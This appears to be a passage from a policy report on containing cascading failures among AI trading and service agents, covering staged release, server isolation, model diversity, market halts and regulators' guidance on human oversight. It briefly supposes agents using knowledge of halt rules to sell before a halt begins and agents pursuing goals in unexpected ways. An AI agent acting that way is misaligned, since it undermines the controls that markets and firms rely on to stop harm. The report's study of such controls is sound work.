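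A staged release offers less protection when agents affect one another. In the network with ten contacts per agent, the simultaneous failure of 1 per cent of the agents brought down all of them. A first stage of that size, which software engineers would consider cautious, could therefore cause the collapse that staging is meant to prevent. A trial can also miss a fault that appears only under stress. If a market has one day of stress in 1,000, a week-long trial has a 0.7 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.999⁷).

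Isolation limits damage even after a release is complete. Amazon engineer Colm MacCárthaigh describes one form of it in *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. Suppose a service has eight servers and one customer's requests crash every server that handles them. Everyone loses the service if all customers share all eight servers, but only a quarter of customers lose it if they are divided evenly among four separate pairs of servers.

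But there are 28 ways to choose two servers from eight. If the service spreads its customers evenly over these pairs, only one customer in 28 has the same pair as the faulty customer and loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one server and can send their requests to the other. The same machines therefore protect customers much better, although customers' software must retry failed requests and the remaining servers must carry the extra load.

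This protects against a harmful request from one customer but not against a faulty program on all eight servers. The evidence for both staging and isolation comes mostly from arithmetic and individual accidents, because companies rarely publish how many faults their trial stages catch or how much those stages delay their products.

### Using different models

Using several AI models protects against shared mistakes, which barriers and pauses do not prevent. Suppose a very large number of agents divide equally among m models. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between the errors of two agents that use the same model, and ρ₂ the correlation between agents that use different ones. Two agents chosen at random use the same model with probability 1/m, so the variance of the average error, as a share of one agent's variance, is

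ρ₂ + (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/m.

With ρ₁ at 0.6 and ρ₂ at 0.3, one model leaves 60 per cent of the variance, two leave 45 per cent, five leave 36 per cent and ten leave 33 per cent. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 30 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the first few added models, and the total benefit depends on how different the models are.

Models from different providers may not be very different. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had developed them, so the diversity that firms can buy may shrink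 as models improve. Different models also wouldn't help much if their owners gave them the same instructions, which is why varying the risk rules worked better than adding providers in Kohli's simulation.

Firms have little reason to use different models from one another because most of the benefit goes to other firms. Suppose the best model earns each of 1,000 firms 100 dollars more than the alternative, but each firm that chooses it adds 30 cents to every firm's expected loss from a shared failure. A firm that switches to the best model gains 99.70 dollars, while the others together lose 299.70. If they all switch, each gains 100 dollars and loses 300, yet no firm would be better off switching back alone.

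Regulators could instead try to make the common supplier more reliable. Britain has powers to regulate companies on which its financial system depends. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry in April for not committing to apply these powers to major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year. The minister responsible expected the first decisions in 2026 on which companies to include. Regulating a supplier could make shared failures rarer, but it would not make the supplier's customers less alike.

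### Proposals for AI agents

In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She suggested using simulations to explore this, along with building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Project Logos, the simulated market that the Bank of England is developing with its partners, is a natural place to test both.

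A trading halt that applied only to AI agents would require the exchange to identify their orders, which ordinary exchanges don't have to do. A halt that applied to everyone would also shut out people like those who bought during the recovery in 2010. Agents with access to the rules might also sell before a halt began. A useful simulation would run the same agents with and without the halt and compare both the price falls before it and the prices afterwards.

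Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild a damaged system from bare machines. She suggested letting one institution take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has done since 2022. These measures would shorten an outage rather than prevent it. They would cost money every year but would not slow the agents on an ordinary day, which makes them attractive if speed helps innovation.

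The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation on 10 June, concentrates on what individual firms can do. Its 12 non-binding practices cover areas such as the board's responsibilities, testing, human oversight and dependence on suppliers. Small firms can apply fewer of them than large ones. The draft warns that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. At one error per 1,000 steps, a 300-step task has a 26 per cent chance of at least one error. The draft also says that as the use of agents grows, people cannot realistically watch their decisions in real time.

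The final version, published on 15 October, gives stronger advice on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions, so a suitable trigger may later need revising.

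Approval triggers preserve most of an agent's speed when conditions are calm and few actions are risky enough to need permission, but they could stop many agents at once when conditions worsen. If 2,000 agents ask for approval together and 20 employees need three minutes for each request, the last agent waits five hours. If thousands of firms choose similar triggers, their agents might all withdraw from a market in the same minute, much as the market makers' programs did in 2010. Guidance that is sensible for each firm could therefore make the market less stable, unless an authority also checks how the firms' triggers work together.

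No published study has tested Breeden's halts or the Board's triggers. The Board's draft includes case studies, but these mostly show what firms gained from AI. One insurer, for instance, cut the time for a preliminary assessment from 1–3 days to about 45 seconds. The case doesn't show whether human oversight would stop a failure from spreading. Experiments with language models have tested message checks and different network layouts, while Kohli's tests of slower trades and trading caps used simulated agents with fixed rules. Batch auctions and staged release have a longer history, but with conventional software.

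### Who could put them into practice

Some of these measures require control over agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues describe three settings (a single organisation, a shared platform and the open internet) that help show who could apply each measure. They do not prescribe particular controls.

| Measure | One organisation | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the system into modules | The owner | The platform, for links between members | Each firm, for its own agents |
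| Halt all activity | The owner | The platform's operator | Nobody |
| Trade in batches | The owner | The platform's operator | Individual marketplaces |
| Release changes in stages | The owner | Members, if the platform requires it | Each firm or model supplier |
| Use a mix of models | The owner | The platform, by limiting each model's share | Nobody |

Most organisations are still in the first column. Reid and colleagues consulted people from some companies and report that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected several agents by design, and that agents dealing with outsiders usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. An owner can test any of these measures now and compare the results without anyone's permission. That becomes much harder once the agents depend on partners, because a firm that slows its own agents can lose business to firms that do not.

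Platforms have more power than a single member but may also be reluctant to use it. A hotel marketplace that processed bookings every five minutes could lose travellers to one that confirmed them immediately. Exchanges face the same pressure. Market-wide halts could work in the United States because every exchange had to stop at the same time. An agent marketplace would probably need a similar rule that also applied to its competitors.

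Model suppliers could act across all three settings. A supplier can release a new model to a few customers first, wherever their agents operate, and can withdraw a faulty model from every customer. But withdrawal also halts the agents that use the model, with no exchange to pause the other side of the market and no auction to restart trading. If a third of the buyers in a market used the faulty model, withdrawing it would stop their errors but also remove a third of the buyers at once.
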